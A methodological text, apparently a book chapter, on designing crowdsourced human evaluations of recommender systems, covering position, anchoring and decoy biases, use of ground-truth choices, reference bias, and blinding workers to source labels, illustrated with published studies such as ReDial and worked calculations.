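Ou and colleagues recommend a hybrid format in which participants drag each option to a position on a quality scale, with ties allowed, which gives both an order and a rating in one action. In the photograph task, people gave higher ratings with this format than with ordinary rating scales. This is weak evidence that the photographs were better, because the layout itself may encourage higher scores and the software that learned from the answers differed between some of the formats. The timing results are safer to apply to recommendation studies.

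Rankings have drawbacks that the table leaves out. One worker's ranking of four lists yields six comparisons, but they all depend on a single reading, so they provide less evidence than six answers from different people. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which collected more than 42,000 comparisons of image pairs from 18 people, cut the number of criteria shown at once from six to three because six tired them. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the impact of cognitive biases in question answering systems*, found that people strongly favoured answers near the top of a list, and more so as the number of answers grew. A three-way ranking may also include the ground truth, which raises separate problems.

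### The same lists in two formats

In *Using Crowdsourcing to Compare Document Recommendation Strategies for Conversations*, Habibi and Popescu-Belis (2012) ran the same comparison on Mechanical Turk in two formats. Their recommender suggests documents during a meeting, related to what people are saying. They ran it on the transcript of one meeting about the design of a television remote control, with Wikipedia as the source of documents.

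One version, KW, searched for words from a prepared list of keywords. Another, AW, searched for everything said apart from very common words. A third, UI (for "user initiative"), answered requests that participants addressed to the system. Nobody had made such requests in the real meeting, so the researchers wrote them into the transcript at 24 points where they thought a participant might ask. They then tested the versions at those points, which favored UI because only UI had a question to answer.

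Each HIT showed a fragment of the conversation and two lists of six documents, in random order. Ten workers judged each of the 24 fragments, giving 240 judgements per comparison. Workers earned $0.02 per HIT and took almost 50 seconds, which the researchers calculated as about $1.60 an hour. Five such experiments took 17 hours and cost $33.

In the two-choice format, workers had to say which list was more relevant. The four-choice format also let them answer that both lists were equally good or equally poor. With the same lists, KW got 45% and UI 55% in the two-choice format, but KW got 35% and UI 65% in the four-choice format. The systems might look nearly equal in the first result, but probably not in the second. The more lopsided comparison of AW with UI moved less, from 30/70 to 26/74.

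Some of the shift may come from how the scores are calculated. In the four-choice format, each list gained half of the "both good" share and lost half of the "both poor" share. If three of ten workers choose KW, five choose UI and two say that both are poor, KW scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and UI scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Rescaled to add up to 100%, as in the published figures, these scores become 33/67. If those two workers had said "both good" instead, the result would be 40/60. So "both poor" answers widen the gap and "both good" answers narrow it, even when no worker changes their mind about which list is better.

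Chance may also explain some of it. The same ten people apparently judged every fragment in a batch, so each cast a tenth of the votes, and one or two unusual workers could move the total by several points.

Habibi and Popescu-Belis tried to make the two formats agree by weighting the workers' votes. Each vote counted in proportion to how closely that worker's choices correlated with the average choices of the other nine. In the batch they describe, these correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.81. The worker at 0.81 matched an expert's answers on 66% of fragments. The worker at 0.12 matched them on 31%, not much better than the 25% expected from clicking at random among four buttons.

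The second set of weights applied to fragments. The researchers treated a fragment on which workers disagreed as difficult and reduced its influence, using entropy, a measure of how evenly the votes split:

weight of a fragment = 1 − entropy of its votes

With two options and entropy in bits, a unanimous fragment has a weight of 1, a 90/10 split has 0.53, a 60/40 split has 0.03, and an even split has 0. The table gives the share for UI against KW at each stage. GLAD, an earlier statistical method, also estimates workers' ability and the difficulty of items.

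| How the votes counted | UI's share, two choices | UI's share, four choices |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 55% | 65% |
| Without the four least reliable workers | 54% | 67% |
| Weighted by worker | 67% | 66% |
| Weighted by worker and fragment | 77% | 74% |
| GLAD | 53% | 77% |

Weighting each worker's judgments brought the results from the formats closer together, but removing the worst workers did not. For AW against UI, worker weights left a gap of six points between the formats (76% and 82%), and adding fragment weights reduced it to four. Habibi and Popescu-Belis present this stability as the method's main advantage.

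But the fragment weights can also exaggerate UI's lead. If a study had only two fragments, and UI won one by 90 to 10 and lost the other by 40 to 60, UI would get 65% with equal weights and 87% with the weights above, which nearly ignore the second fragment. An even split may mean that the fragment was confusing, but it may also mean that the two lists were equally good, and then a low weight discards evidence of a tie. Two formats can therefore agree on 75% when the systems are much closer than that, and the actual study had no independent measure to show whether 55% or 77% was nearer the truth.

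Worker weights are easier to defend for a question such as "which list is relevant to this conversation?" than for questions of taste. If workers judge films by their own taste, the one horror fan in a group of ten will disagree with the others and get a lower weight. A careful paper would report the unweighted counts first and then show what the weights changed.

### Position bias

Workers often favour an option because of its position on the screen. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 novice judges two search result pages that were identical except that one had a white background and the other a neon green one that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. In more than 50,000 comparisons of ordinary pages by experienced judges, the page on the left had an advantage of only about 2%, but that is still enough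 to matter when a researcher is testing a small improvement.

A simple model shows what position bias does to a win rate. Suppose that a share s of workers always clicks left, and that the rest look at the films and prefer the new model's with probability p. The model's win rate is then

- s + (1 − s)p if its film is always on the left;
- (1 − s)p if its film is always on the right;
- 0.5s + (1 − s)p if the position is random, since the careless workers then choose the model half of the time.

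If 30% of workers always click left and 70% of the others prefer *Moon*, then *Moon* wins 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79% of comparisons when it is on the left and 49% when it is on the right. A researcher who always puts the model's pick, *Moon*, on the right would conclude that the two systems are tied. If its position is random, *Moon* wins 0.15 + 0.49 = 64% of comparisons.

Randomising positions removes the unfair advantage but does not recover the 70%. Subtracting one half from the last formula gives (1 − s)(p − 0.5), so the model's lead over an even split shrinks by the share of careless workers, here from 20 points to 14. If the careful workers have no preference, the result is 50% whatever s is, so random positions cannot create a false lead. However, a real lead becomes harder to detect, because the number of judgements needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead. Detecting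 a lead of 14 points takes about twice as many as detecting one of 20. Randomising also does not improve the individual answers. With AI judges, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that balancing positions improved agreement with people only when the judge had a strong bias beforehand.

The difference between the two fixed positions is exactly s, so a researcher who records positions can estimate it. For the novice judges and the green page, s is 0.32 − 0.21 = 0.11, and p is 0.21 ÷ 0.89, or about 24%. A quarter of attentive people are unlikely to like reading text on neon green, so some of the judges were probably clicking at random. This calculation does not detect random clicks because they fall equally on both sides.

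Real workers are also less rigid than the model. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers picked which of several images most resembled a reference image, and they favoured the slots closest to the reference. The bias was stronger when the choices were very similar, which the researchers attribute to reviewers who could not see a best answer. The overall effect on their results was small, but the pattern suggests that position bias in recommendation studies will be worst when comparing two good systems of similar quality, which is often what a study is meant to do.

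The researcher should draw the order separately for each worker and each pair. Habibi and Popescu-Belis randomised positions across HITs, which may mean that all ten workers saw the same order for a given fragment. With one random draw for each of 24 fragments, one of the two systems would come first for at least 15 of them in about three studies out of ten. If 30% of workers always choose the first list, a 15 to 9 split adds nearly four percentage points to that system's share of the choices. Thomas and colleagues recommend balancing instead, so that each system appears equally often on each side. With ten workers per pair, five would see each order.

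Random positions also make it possible to test a single worker. If the side is random for every pair, a worker who judges on merit clicks left about half of the time, even one who prefers the same system every time. Suppose that Ben judges 20 pairs and clicks left in 16 of them. The probability of 16 or more left clicks is

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2²⁰ = 6,196 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.006

where the numbers on top count the ways to click left 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 times. Ben might equally have favoured the right, so the researcher doubles this to about 0.012.

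That looks like strong evidence against one worker chosen in advance, but among 200 honest workers, two or three would produce a pattern at least this lopsided by luck. To keep the chance of wrongly accusing anybody below 5% across all 200, the researcher would need at least 19 of 20 clicks on one side. The test also misses mild habits. For example, a worker who clicks left 13 times in 20 has a p-value of 0.26. The test is good at finding people who never read the screen, but comparing the two orders across the whole study is a better check for weak biases.

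### What comes first and what stands alongside

What people have just seen also affects how they judge a recommendation. Psychologists call this anchoring when early information pulls later judgements towards it. Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, tested it by asking Mechanical Turk workers whether a document was relevant to a topic. One group first saw only the document's age, its length and a meaningless random number labelled "k-Index". They had to answer from these details alone, then saw the text and could change their answer. Another group saw everything at once. The first group's answers matched expert labels 67% of the time and the second group's 81%. Accuracy did not suffer when workers saw the text first and the useless details afterwards.

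A film study would repeat this mistake if it asked workers to rate *Moon* from its poster and then let them revise the rating after reading the plot. A study that needs both ratings should collect them from different workers.

Anchors can also carry over from one case to the next. Bing judges who called the first page of a session "perfect" were 47% more likely than usual to use that label later on, though the influence of the first label faded after about ten pages. *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation* (Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz, 2015) also found anchoring in successive judgements. The direction of the effect is less certain, because Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges who began with 20 good documents became harsher afterwards. Either way, a worker who starts with ten excellent lists will judge the eleventh differently from one who starts with ten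 poor ones, so each worker should see the cases in random order, with all conditions mixed together.

A third option can change how workers compare the first two. A decoy, which is similar to another option but clearly worse, makes the better one more attractive. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) gives the example of a 250 ml bottle of water that makes a 500 ml bottle look like a bargain. Eickhoff had workers rank three documents, only one of which was relevant. When the third document was unrelated to the other two, workers ranked the irrelevant second document first 12% of the time. When the third was a worse version of the second, they did so 35% of the time.

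Recommender studies can create decoys by accident. If a team asks workers to rank lists from its new model, last year's version and a rival system, the workers see two similar lists, and the weaker one may make the stronger one look better. Showing only two lists at a time avoids this but requires more screens.

Such biases can change which system ranks first. Eickhoff used the workers' labels to rank search systems from past competitions and measured how closely the ranking correlated with one based on expert labels, where 1 means the same order. Across eight sets of systems, the correlation was 0.74 to 0.93 for labels from a plain task and 0.53 to 0.72 for labels from the two-step anchoring task. Thomas and colleagues consider these extreme cases, because Eickhoff designed the screens to produce the biases. Ordinary studies will probably be less affected. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive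 Biases in Crowdsourcing*, by Draws, Rieger and colleagues, has twelve items for finding such problems before a study starts.

### Details that must match

Workers can only judge what the screen shows, so any difference in presentation becomes part of the comparison. Moraes and colleagues took 946 pairs of similar products from the logs of a large online shop and asked 420 workers on the platform Figure Eight which product in each pair was of better quality. The share of workers preferring a product correlated at 0.50 with its relative price, 0.28 with the length of its title and 0.22 with the length of its description. Expensive products may really be better, and good sellers may write more. But a recommender that favours expensive products or products with long descriptions could win a worker study for that reason alone.

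The same study found almost no relation (0.06) between workers' judgments and what customers had bought. Workers were asked about quality, while customers also had to pay, so the workers were not necessarily wrong. The result is a reason to ask workers about the decision users face, and to show them the price if users would see it.

Before launching a side-by-side task, the researcher should compare the options on at least these details, which also helps to remove clues to the source:

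- **List length.** Ten films offer more chances of a hit than five. Habibi and Popescu-Belis kept the first six documents from each system. If one system often returns fewer, the researcher can cut both lists to the shorter length, unless short lists are part of what the site would really show.
- **Images.** *Moon* with a poster against *Titanic* with a grey box tests the poster. Image sizes should match too.
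- **Prices.** Either every option shows its price or none does. A mixture invites workers to guess the missing one.
- **Descriptions.** Plot summaries should come from the same kind of source and have roughly the same length, so that a long summary on one side does not make its film look better.

Missing information distorts ratings particularly badly. In another of Eickhoff's experiments, workers called 59% of documents relevant when the screen listed three extra details about each one, but only 44% when those details read "unknown", even though the details had almost no bearing on relevance. This puts systems that recommend obscure items at a disadvantage, since *Solaris* is more likely than *Titanic* to lack a trailer or a cast photograph. If a field is empty for some films, the simplest solution is to omit it for all of them.

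## Showing the ground truth next to the systems' outputs

After matching the options for length, pictures and prices, the researcher has to decide whether workers should also see what the user really chose. Suppose Ana watched *Jurassic Park* next, and the systems recommended *Moon* and *Titanic*. The researcher can show all three films as competing options without telling workers that Ana picked one of them. Alternatively, the researcher can label *Jurassic Park* "Ana watched this next" and ask workers to judge the other two films against it. The researcher can also use real choices as a hidden check, by including a few cases where a careful person should prefer the real choice and discarding the answers of anyone who keeps choosing something else.

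| Role of the ground truth | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled competitor | How often workers like a system's pick as much as a real choice | Whether either one is good, if workers only rank them |
| Labelled reference | How close a system's pick comes to the real choice | Whether a pick is better than the real choice |
| Hidden check | Whether a worker is reading the screen | Anything about the systems |

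A paper should state which role it used, because the same percentage can mean different things. If 40% of workers prefer *Moon* to an unlabelled *Jurassic Park*, the model's recommendation compares fairly well with a real choice. If 40% still prefer *Moon* when a note tells them that Ana watched *Jurassic Park*, they are disagreeing with the researcher's label, and either the model is very good or the workers didn't read the note.

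### The ReDial ranking study

Li, Kahou and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Conversational Recommendations*, included the ground truth, unlabelled, among the outputs being compared. To train a chatbot that recommends films, they paired up workers on Mechanical Turk and had them type to each other. One worker, the seeker, described the films they liked, and the other, the recommender, suggested some. The resulting dataset, ReDial, contains 10,006 conversations. Every message from a human recommender is a ground truth, since it records what a person said at that point.

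To test the chatbot, the researchers gave ten participants ten of these conversations. At each point where the human recommender had spoken, participants saw three replies in random order: the human's, the new model's, and one from HRED, a general dialogue model that served as the baseline. Participants ranked the replies from 1 to 3, with ties allowed. The ten conversations contained 56 such points, so the ten participants completed 560 ranking tasks.

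| Reply | Times ranked first | Share of the 560 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human recommender | 349 | 62% |
| New model | 267 | 48% |
| HRED | 223 | 40% |

The shares add up to 150% because of ties. The 560 tasks had 349 + 267 + 223 = 839 first places, 279 more than the number of tasks. A two-way tie for first adds one extra first place and a three-way tie adds two. The number of tasks with a tie for first was therefore between 140 (if all but one of the ties were three-way) and 279 (if all were two-way), which is between a quarter and a half of the tasks.

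The model's 48% is therefore not a win rate. The totals can still be compared by subtraction, because a task in which the model and HRED shared first place adds one to both totals and cancels out. The model came first without HRED in 44 more tasks than HRED came first without the model, or 8% of all tasks. The human reply led the model by 82 tasks, or 15%. Even these leads are uncertain, because all 560 answers come from the same ten people judging the same 56 points.

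Many of the ties probably came from small talk. In a sample conversation from Li and colleagues, all three replies to the opening are a greeting with an offer of help or a question about taste, and a judge could reasonably call them tied. Later the seeker, who wants something suspenseful but suitable for a family, asks for another suggestion. The human offers *Planet of the Apes* and the model offers *Star Wars* films, while HRED brings up *The Last House on the Left*, a brutal horror film. Researchers can learn about recommendation quality only from the second set of replies. Li and colleagues suggest that later studies ask separately which reply gives the best recommendation and which is the most fluent.

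The conversations in this study came from Mechanical Turk, but the paper does not say where the ten judges came from. Manzoor and Jannach (2021), in *Generation-based vs. Retrieval-based Conversational Recommendation*, remark that little is known about the judges' recruitment or instructions. The study is therefore weak evidence about what Mechanical Turk workers prefer.

### Ranked above the baseline, but still poor

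A ranking or a side-by-side choice doesn't show whether the best option is any good. Jannach and Manzoor (2020) raised this objection in *End-to-End Learning for Conversational Recommendation* and then tested it. They ran the 2018 model, which they call DeepCRS, on 70 ReDial conversations using its developers' code. A doctoral student from outside the field and one of the two researchers then marked each reply as meaningful or not at that point in the conversation. The two raters agreed on about 93% of the replies.

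Thirty-one percent of the model's 399 replies were not meaningful. The judges accepted 60% of its 106 recommendations. They rejected suggestions such as *The Secret Life of Pets*, a cartoon about animals, for a seeker who had praised *Avengers: Infinity War*. Only 5 of the 70 conversations had no faulty reply.

Small talk raised the model's score here too. The judges classed 132 of the replies as chit-chat and accepted 85% of those. Of the other 267 replies, 165 (62%) made sense. If the 2018 study had the same share of chit-chat, about 185 of its ranking tasks would have involved greetings and thanks, more than the minimum of 140 ties.

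Jannach and Manzoor also found that the model's 399 replies used only 46 different sentences. Apart from the film titles, all 46 appeared in the training conversations, either word for word or with the words in a different order. So the judges in 2018 were mostly comparing what a person typed in this conversation with what someone else typed in another. Their rankings reflect how well the model picked a sentence and a film, and are little evidence of whether it writes like a human.

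Including the human reply in the 2018 ranking partly addresses the objection, because it gives a standard that does not depend on HRED. But a model's reply that ranks second to the human's may be nearly as good or may be nonsense. The human standard is also uneven. Jannach and Manzoor judged 9 of the 70 original conversations to be broken, including one in which the seeker wanted no recommendation and only said which film they were going to watch.

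Manzoor and Jannach's own figures have a weakness with the same cause, since their judges saw the human's reply next to the system's. In a longer version of the work, *Conversational Recommendation based on End-to-end Learning* (2021), they acknowledge that some judges may have compared the two replies. They consider the risk modest because the two judges agreed so often. But two judges who both rely on the same human reply will also agree, so high agreement doesn't rule out this bias. The 31% may be somewhat too high if judges rejected sensible replies for differing from the human's.

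### How the baseline changes the verdict

How good DeepCRS looks has depended heavily on what it was compared with. KBRD, a later chatbot trained on the same conversations, also uses a database of facts about films.

| Comparison | Judges | Result, best first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCRS's developers, 2018 | 10 participants | Human 349, DeepCRS 267, HRED 223 first places |
| KBRD's developers, 2019 | 10 people with knowledge of linguistics | KBRD 1.99, DeepCRS 1.73 out of 3 |
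| Against a retrieval method, 2021 | 60 participants | Retrieval 3.71, KBRD 3.46, DeepCRS 3.13 out of 5 |
| Against hand-written rules, 2021 | 58 participants | Rules 3.77, KBRD 3.52, DeepCRS 3.07 out of 5 |

The retrieval method finds the five seeker messages in ReDial that most resemble the latest one and collects the human answers that followed them. A few rules choose one of those answers, and a separate recommender fills in the film title. Manzoor and Jannach recruited 87 people through Mechanical Turk and among their own contacts, and removed 27 who failed an attention check. The remaining 60 each rated three replies at nine points in the conversations, in random order, on a scale from "entirely meaningless" to "perfectly meaningful". All the differences between the systems were statistically significant. The hand-written system in the last row is simpler than the retrieval method,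 with a few dozen if-statements and a stock of ready-made answers.

DeepCRS thus went from beating its baseline to last place in three comparisons. A reader of the 2018 paper alone could have taken it for an advance. It did improve on HRED, but that ranking didn't show that picking an old answer by similarity would have done better still. Including the human reply doesn't help with this, because a company can't install it. The company needs to know whether the new model beats the cheapest alternative it could install, so that alternative's output has to be on the screen as well.

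The 2021 studies left the human reply out, which makes the retrieval method's 3.71 out of 5 hard to interpret. ReDial conversations are often stilted because the workers who wrote them were told to mention at least four films and write roughly ten messages, so even the human replies might have scored well below 5. The retrieval method would be far behind human replies that scored 4.6, but close to ones that scored 3.9. Mixing in the human replies without a label and asking for a separate rating of each reply would have measured both the human score and the gap, though workers would have had one more reply to read per screen.

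### Why a real choice can lose

Workers can rate a model's recommendations above the ground truth. This cannot happen in an offline test, where the score counts matches with the ground truth. Such a result usually has more ordinary explanations, though a paper that reports it may seem to claim that the model can predict what users want better than the users can.

As with offline scores, the logged choice may not have been Ana's best option, and it depended partly on what the site showed her. In *Deep Research for Recommender Systems*, Ou, Wu and colleagues (2026) used shopping logs from the Chinese site Tmall. They did not train their model to reproduce the exact order of people's clicks because, they note, page layout and the position of recommendations easily influence it. Some choices also have causes that no log contains, such as a visit from Ana's nephew.

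A worker sees none of this, and after Ana's three earlier films *Moon* looks like a more natural choice than *Jurassic Park*. Suppose that 60% of logged choices fit the user's history and that workers split evenly between those and the model's picks. Suppose also that the other 40% look out of character, and that workers prefer the model's pick in 90% of those cases. The model then wins

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

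of all comparisons. Yet it has done nothing better than offer typical films every time, while real people sometimes do untypical things. The 66% does show that workers found the picks plausible. It doesn't show that users would have been happier with them.

A researcher can examine this by having other workers rate how well each logged choice fits the history, without showing them any competing item. If the model wins mainly where the logged choice fits badly, it has matched typical choices rather than improved on them. If it also wins where the logged choice fits well, the evidence for the model is stronger, although third-party judges still have trouble judging a stranger's taste.

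Workers can also prefer the ground truth because it contains details that no system could have known. Antognini, Musat and Faltings (2020), in *Interacting with Explanations through Critiquing*, built a system that explains its hotel recommendations. They used passages from guests' reviews as raw material, and had Mechanical Turk workers judge such extracted passages in one task and generated explanations in another. One review in the paper praises a hotel for holding the guest's rooms past its usual cut-off time. The guest wrote this after the stay, whereas a recommendation has to come before it. If a study shows review passages and generated explanations on one screen, workers may well prefer the review passages because of such details, and the gap will look like a failure of the model.

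### Telling workers which answer was real

Researchers label the ground truth because it makes the task easier. A worker who knows nothing about Ana can still see whether *Moon* resembles what she watched. But the label can cause reference bias, where judges favour outputs that resemble the labelled answer and mark down good ones that differ from it.

Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, where judges who cannot read the original language often compare a computer's translation with a human one. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) used 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences, each of which also had four professional translations. Twenty English speakers, in four groups of five, rated from 1 to 5 how much of the professional translation's meaning the machine version kept. Each group saw a different professional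 translation. The groups' average scores were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74, although they all rated the same machine translations. One of these was "But all this is beyond the control of you". The group whose professional translation used nearly the same words gave it 3.4, and the groups whose translations paraphrased the idea gave it 2.0, 2.0 and 2.8.

Judges who shared a reference also agreed with each other slightly more than judges with different references. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.197 for the first group and 0.163 for the second.

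Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed the data and disputed the conclusion. After they corrected several mistakes in Fomicheva and Specia's margins of error for the kappa values, the margins overlapped, so the difference in agreement could be due to chance. They also doubted the gap in average scores. The highest and lowest groups were 0.76 points apart, but within one group, whose judges all saw the same reference, the most generous judge was 0.97 points above the strictest. In their own experiment with quality-controlled crowdworkers, they found no significant evidence of reference bias.

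The correction to the kappa values looks sound, but the argument about the averages is weaker because it compares single judges with groups of five. Averaging reduces the effect of differences in strictness between judges. Ma and colleagues report spreads of 0.55 to 0.97 inside the four groups, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.33 between judges. For averages of five, it would be 0.33 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.15, and the highest and lowest of four such averages would typically lie about 0.3 apart. A gap of 0.76 would be rare if differences in strictness were the only cause. This rough estimate assumes that the groups were alike to begin with.

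So the reference on the screen probably did affect the scores, but it is less clear that judges were rewarding resemblance to it. Fomicheva and Specia also report BLEU, an automatic score for how many words and phrases two texts share. The reference that led to the highest human scores shared the fewest words and phrases with the machine's output. Perhaps some references were easier to understand or closer to the original. The researchers had also picked the sentences for which the machine output's resemblance to the four references varied most, so the effect on ordinary material is likely to be smaller. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that two studies found the bias and one did not.

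The risk seems greater for recommendations than for translations, because two good translations of a text must at least be similar in meaning, while two good films for Ana need not resemble each other at all. The label also favors the baseline, which has *Jurassic Park* second on its list of popular films. A worker who has just read that Ana watched it will give the list credit for it, so the workers' ratings will repeat the offline test.

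Ou, Wu and colleagues come close to this in their evaluation of RecPilot, which writes a shopper a short report comparing products instead of showing a list. Ten people scored reports from RecPilot and six other systems from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which system had written each report. The judges knew what the customer had bought. Their instructions called the purchase the "absolute anchor for accuracy" and told them to treat it as the best choice by definition. A report whose main recommendation was the purchased item, or a perfectly matching substitute, earned a 5 for accuracy, and a report that missed the item and anything like it earned a 1.

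Human judges add something here, since an automatic recall score gives no credit for a near-identical refrigerator. But if a report found a cheaper refrigerator that used less power and the customer would have preferred it, judging accuracy against the purchase counts against the report. RecPilot scored 4.36 on accuracy and its closest rivals scored 4.25. Its clearest lead was on novelty, 4.06 against 3.13, which the judges did not have to measure against the purchase. The accuracy scores are best read as a measure of how often the reports matched what people bought, with some allowance for substitutes.

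This problem gets worse as systems improve. *REBEAL* (2026) argues that human references are no longer the best translations available, so a judge who scores by closeness to the reference will mark a better translation down. A study testing whether a model surpasses real choices has to show those choices without labeling them as the ground truth.

When the user's real choice is shown as a labelled reference, workers also can't rate it as one of the candidates. The same problem arose at WMT 2019, an annual competition between translation systems. The organisers could hide the human translation among the machine translations when judges worked from the original text. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* explains that they needed a second human translation to compete when judges worked from a reference instead. A recommender study can do the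 same by holding out two of each user's choices, showing one as the labelled reference and mixing the other, unlabelled, with the recommendations. The second choice's score shows how workers rate something the user really picked under the same conditions, and a model that scores close to it is doing about as well as the test can show.

### The real choice as a hidden check

Using the ground truth to catch careless workers can also exclude honest workers who prefer a different reply. In 38% of the ReDial tasks, participants did not put the human reply first. Suppose that honest workers prefer something else this often, and that a study discards every worker who fails to put the human reply first in each of three test cases. An honest worker passes with probability 0.62³ ≈ 0.24, so the check removes about three in four honest workers. The remaining workers are those who prefer human replies,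 so the study will report that people prefer human replies.

The ground truth is a reliable check on workers' attention only when the answer is obvious. If a viewer watched the first two *Lord of the Rings* films and then the third, a worker who picks a random romantic comedy over the third film is probably not reading. Researchers can find such cases by showing candidates to a few careful people beforehand and keeping the ones they all agree on.

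In their comparison with hand-written rules, Manzoor and Jannach planted a meaningless reply instead of showing the ground truth. Participants failed if they rated it 4 or 5. A single planted reply like this misses 60% of people who click at random on a five-point scale. Some careful participants may also have failed, because 13 of the 34 people the researchers had invited personally did so, compared with 55 of the 103 from Mechanical Turk. Either more than a third of the personal contacts were careless, or the planted reply made more sense to them than the researchers had intended.

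## Blinding workers to the source

Blinding keeps workers from knowing whether an output comes from the ground truth, the baseline or the model, so that the source doesn't affect their judgment. For example, some workers who prefer *Moon* to *Titanic* for Ana would change their answer after learning that a program picked *Moon* and a film critic picked *Titanic*. A paper's claim that workers were blinded may not hold, because outputs often carry traces of where they came from. Blinding is also the wrong choice for some questions, such as how customers of a film service will respond to its recommendations, because they usually know that a program chooses their films.

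### What a label does to the verdict

People's opinions of machine recommendations can differ from the quality of the recommendations. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, compared a recommender system with people at predicting which jokes somebody would find funny, a task that ought to favour humans. Cass Sunstein described an early version in the Valley News (2016). Sixty-one pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, mostly friends or relatives, rated 12 jokes each. Everyone then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. The program also used four ratings, but it had access to ratings from 454 people too, and it predicted better.

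In the published study, the program picked the jokes that people found funniest slightly more often than humans did (61% versus 57%), according to a Forbes article quoted in *It's No Joke*. This was even though 71% of the participants had known their partner for more than five years.

People were still averse to relying on the program, and Yeomans and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that human recommending is easier to understand. If a study labels one list "chosen by a program" and the other "chosen by a friend", its result mixes this aversion with the quality of the lists, and a four-point lead could easily disappear.

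Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured how much source labels can change people's and language models' choices. They took thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had the language model GPT-4 write a version in each of the same styles. Each of 556 people compared five pairs and chose the passage that better matched the style. They were randomly assigned to see only the letters "A" and "B", correct source labels, or swapped labels. Thirteen language models did the same task.

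| What the judge saw | People choosing the AI passage | Language models choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| "A" and "B" only | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Readers who weren't told the source slightly preferred the AI passages. This preference disappeared when the passages were labelled correctly and grew when the labels were swapped. Choices differed by 13.7 percentage points between the two labelled groups, although both read the same text.

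However, the labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some of their effect on people may come from Queneau's fame. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a bias of similar size, but they ran this version only on language models. In a recommendation study, the label "picked by an editor" may therefore influence workers less than the name of a critic they admire.

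Labels may also matter less when workers can check the answer. One of Queneau's styles avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt at it used the letter nine times. GPT-4's version was chosen by 12 of the 31 people who saw correct labels, but by only 6 of the 33 who were told Queneau wrote it. The sample is small, but it suggests that a human label doesn't make people prefer a text that visibly breaks the rule. Workers can't check in this way whether Ana would like *Solaris*, so labels probably affect judgements of a stranger's taste more than judgements of whether two films are alike.

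A label can also make workers worse at telling good from bad. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 Prolific workers comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy. Each worker saw the comments under one of four labels or with no label, and rated how logical each one was from 1 to 5. The label made little difference to ratings of the sound comments, but the fallacious ones averaged 3.35 when credited to a human, 2.53 when credited to AI and 2.40 without a label. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was 1.47 points without a label and only 0.42 under the human label. Workers under the two labels that put a human first also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

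If recommendations work the same way, labeling a list as human-made would help a poor list more than a good one. A list for Ana containing one absurd film might lose to a sensible list in a blind test but tie with it when credited to a critic.

Blinding is still necessary when a language model replaces the workers. The models in Haverals and Martin's experiment reacted to source labels about two and a half times as strongly as people did, while the three models that Nahar and colleagues tested barely reacted. The two studies used different tasks and models, so a researcher who uses a model as judge would have to test it on the actual task, and hiding the source is easier.

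### Labels on recommendations themselves

Beel, Langer and Genzmehr (2013), in *Sponsored vs. Organic (Research Paper) Recommendations and the Impact of Labeling*, studied labels in a working recommender. Their program, Docear, helps academics manage their reading and suggests research papers. The researchers randomly varied the heading above the suggestions. Some users saw "Research Papers", some saw a version with "(Sponsored)" or "(Advertisement)" added, and some saw no heading. The algorithm stayed the same, and every link led to a free paper. The study covered 22,452 recommendations to 587 users.

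Users clicked 8.86% of the recommendations under ordinary headings and 5.86% of those under commercial ones, but a few users who click often can dominate such a rate. Beel and colleagues give the example of one user who clicks all 50 recommendations she receives while 95 others receive ten each and click none. The overall click rate is 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%, but the average of the 96 users' own rates is about 1%. When the researchers averaged over users in this way, the rates were nearly equal, at 5.21% for ordinary headings and 4.91% for commercial ones.

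Recommendations without a heading had the highest click rates, at 9.87% overall and 8.76% when averaged per user. The evidence that any label puts people off is therefore more consistent than the evidence that a commercial label does, though Beel and colleagues warn that some headings were shown to only a dozen users.

The predicted ratings that film sites often show next to films can also act as labels. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues found that users' own ratings moved towards the prediction on the screen whether or not it was accurate, although users could tell when a system was manipulating its predictions. If the new model's films appear with "4.6 stars predicted for this viewer" and the baseline's films with nothing, workers' ratings will partly reflect the prediction. Researchers should hide predictions unless they want to test them as a feature.

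### Who should not know, and how to arrange it

The person who writes the task can also bias the result, because they select the posters, shorten the plot summaries and pick the practice example. If they hope *Moon* will win, they may give it the better poster without meaning to.

The person who removes bad data can do more damage. Suppose 100 workers choose between the two films and *Moon* wins by 52 to 48. Ten workers finished suspiciously fast, and seven of them chose *Titanic*. Removing those ten leaves *Moon* with 49 of 90 votes, or 54%. Another eight workers left the comment box empty, and six of them chose *Titanic*. Removing them too leaves *Moon* with 47 of 82, or 57%. Both exclusions sound reasonable, but anybody who can see how they change the result will struggle to judge them fairly. The analyst has the same problem when deciding how to count ties.

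A small team can blind all of these people, except that somebody has to know which output is which while preparing the files.

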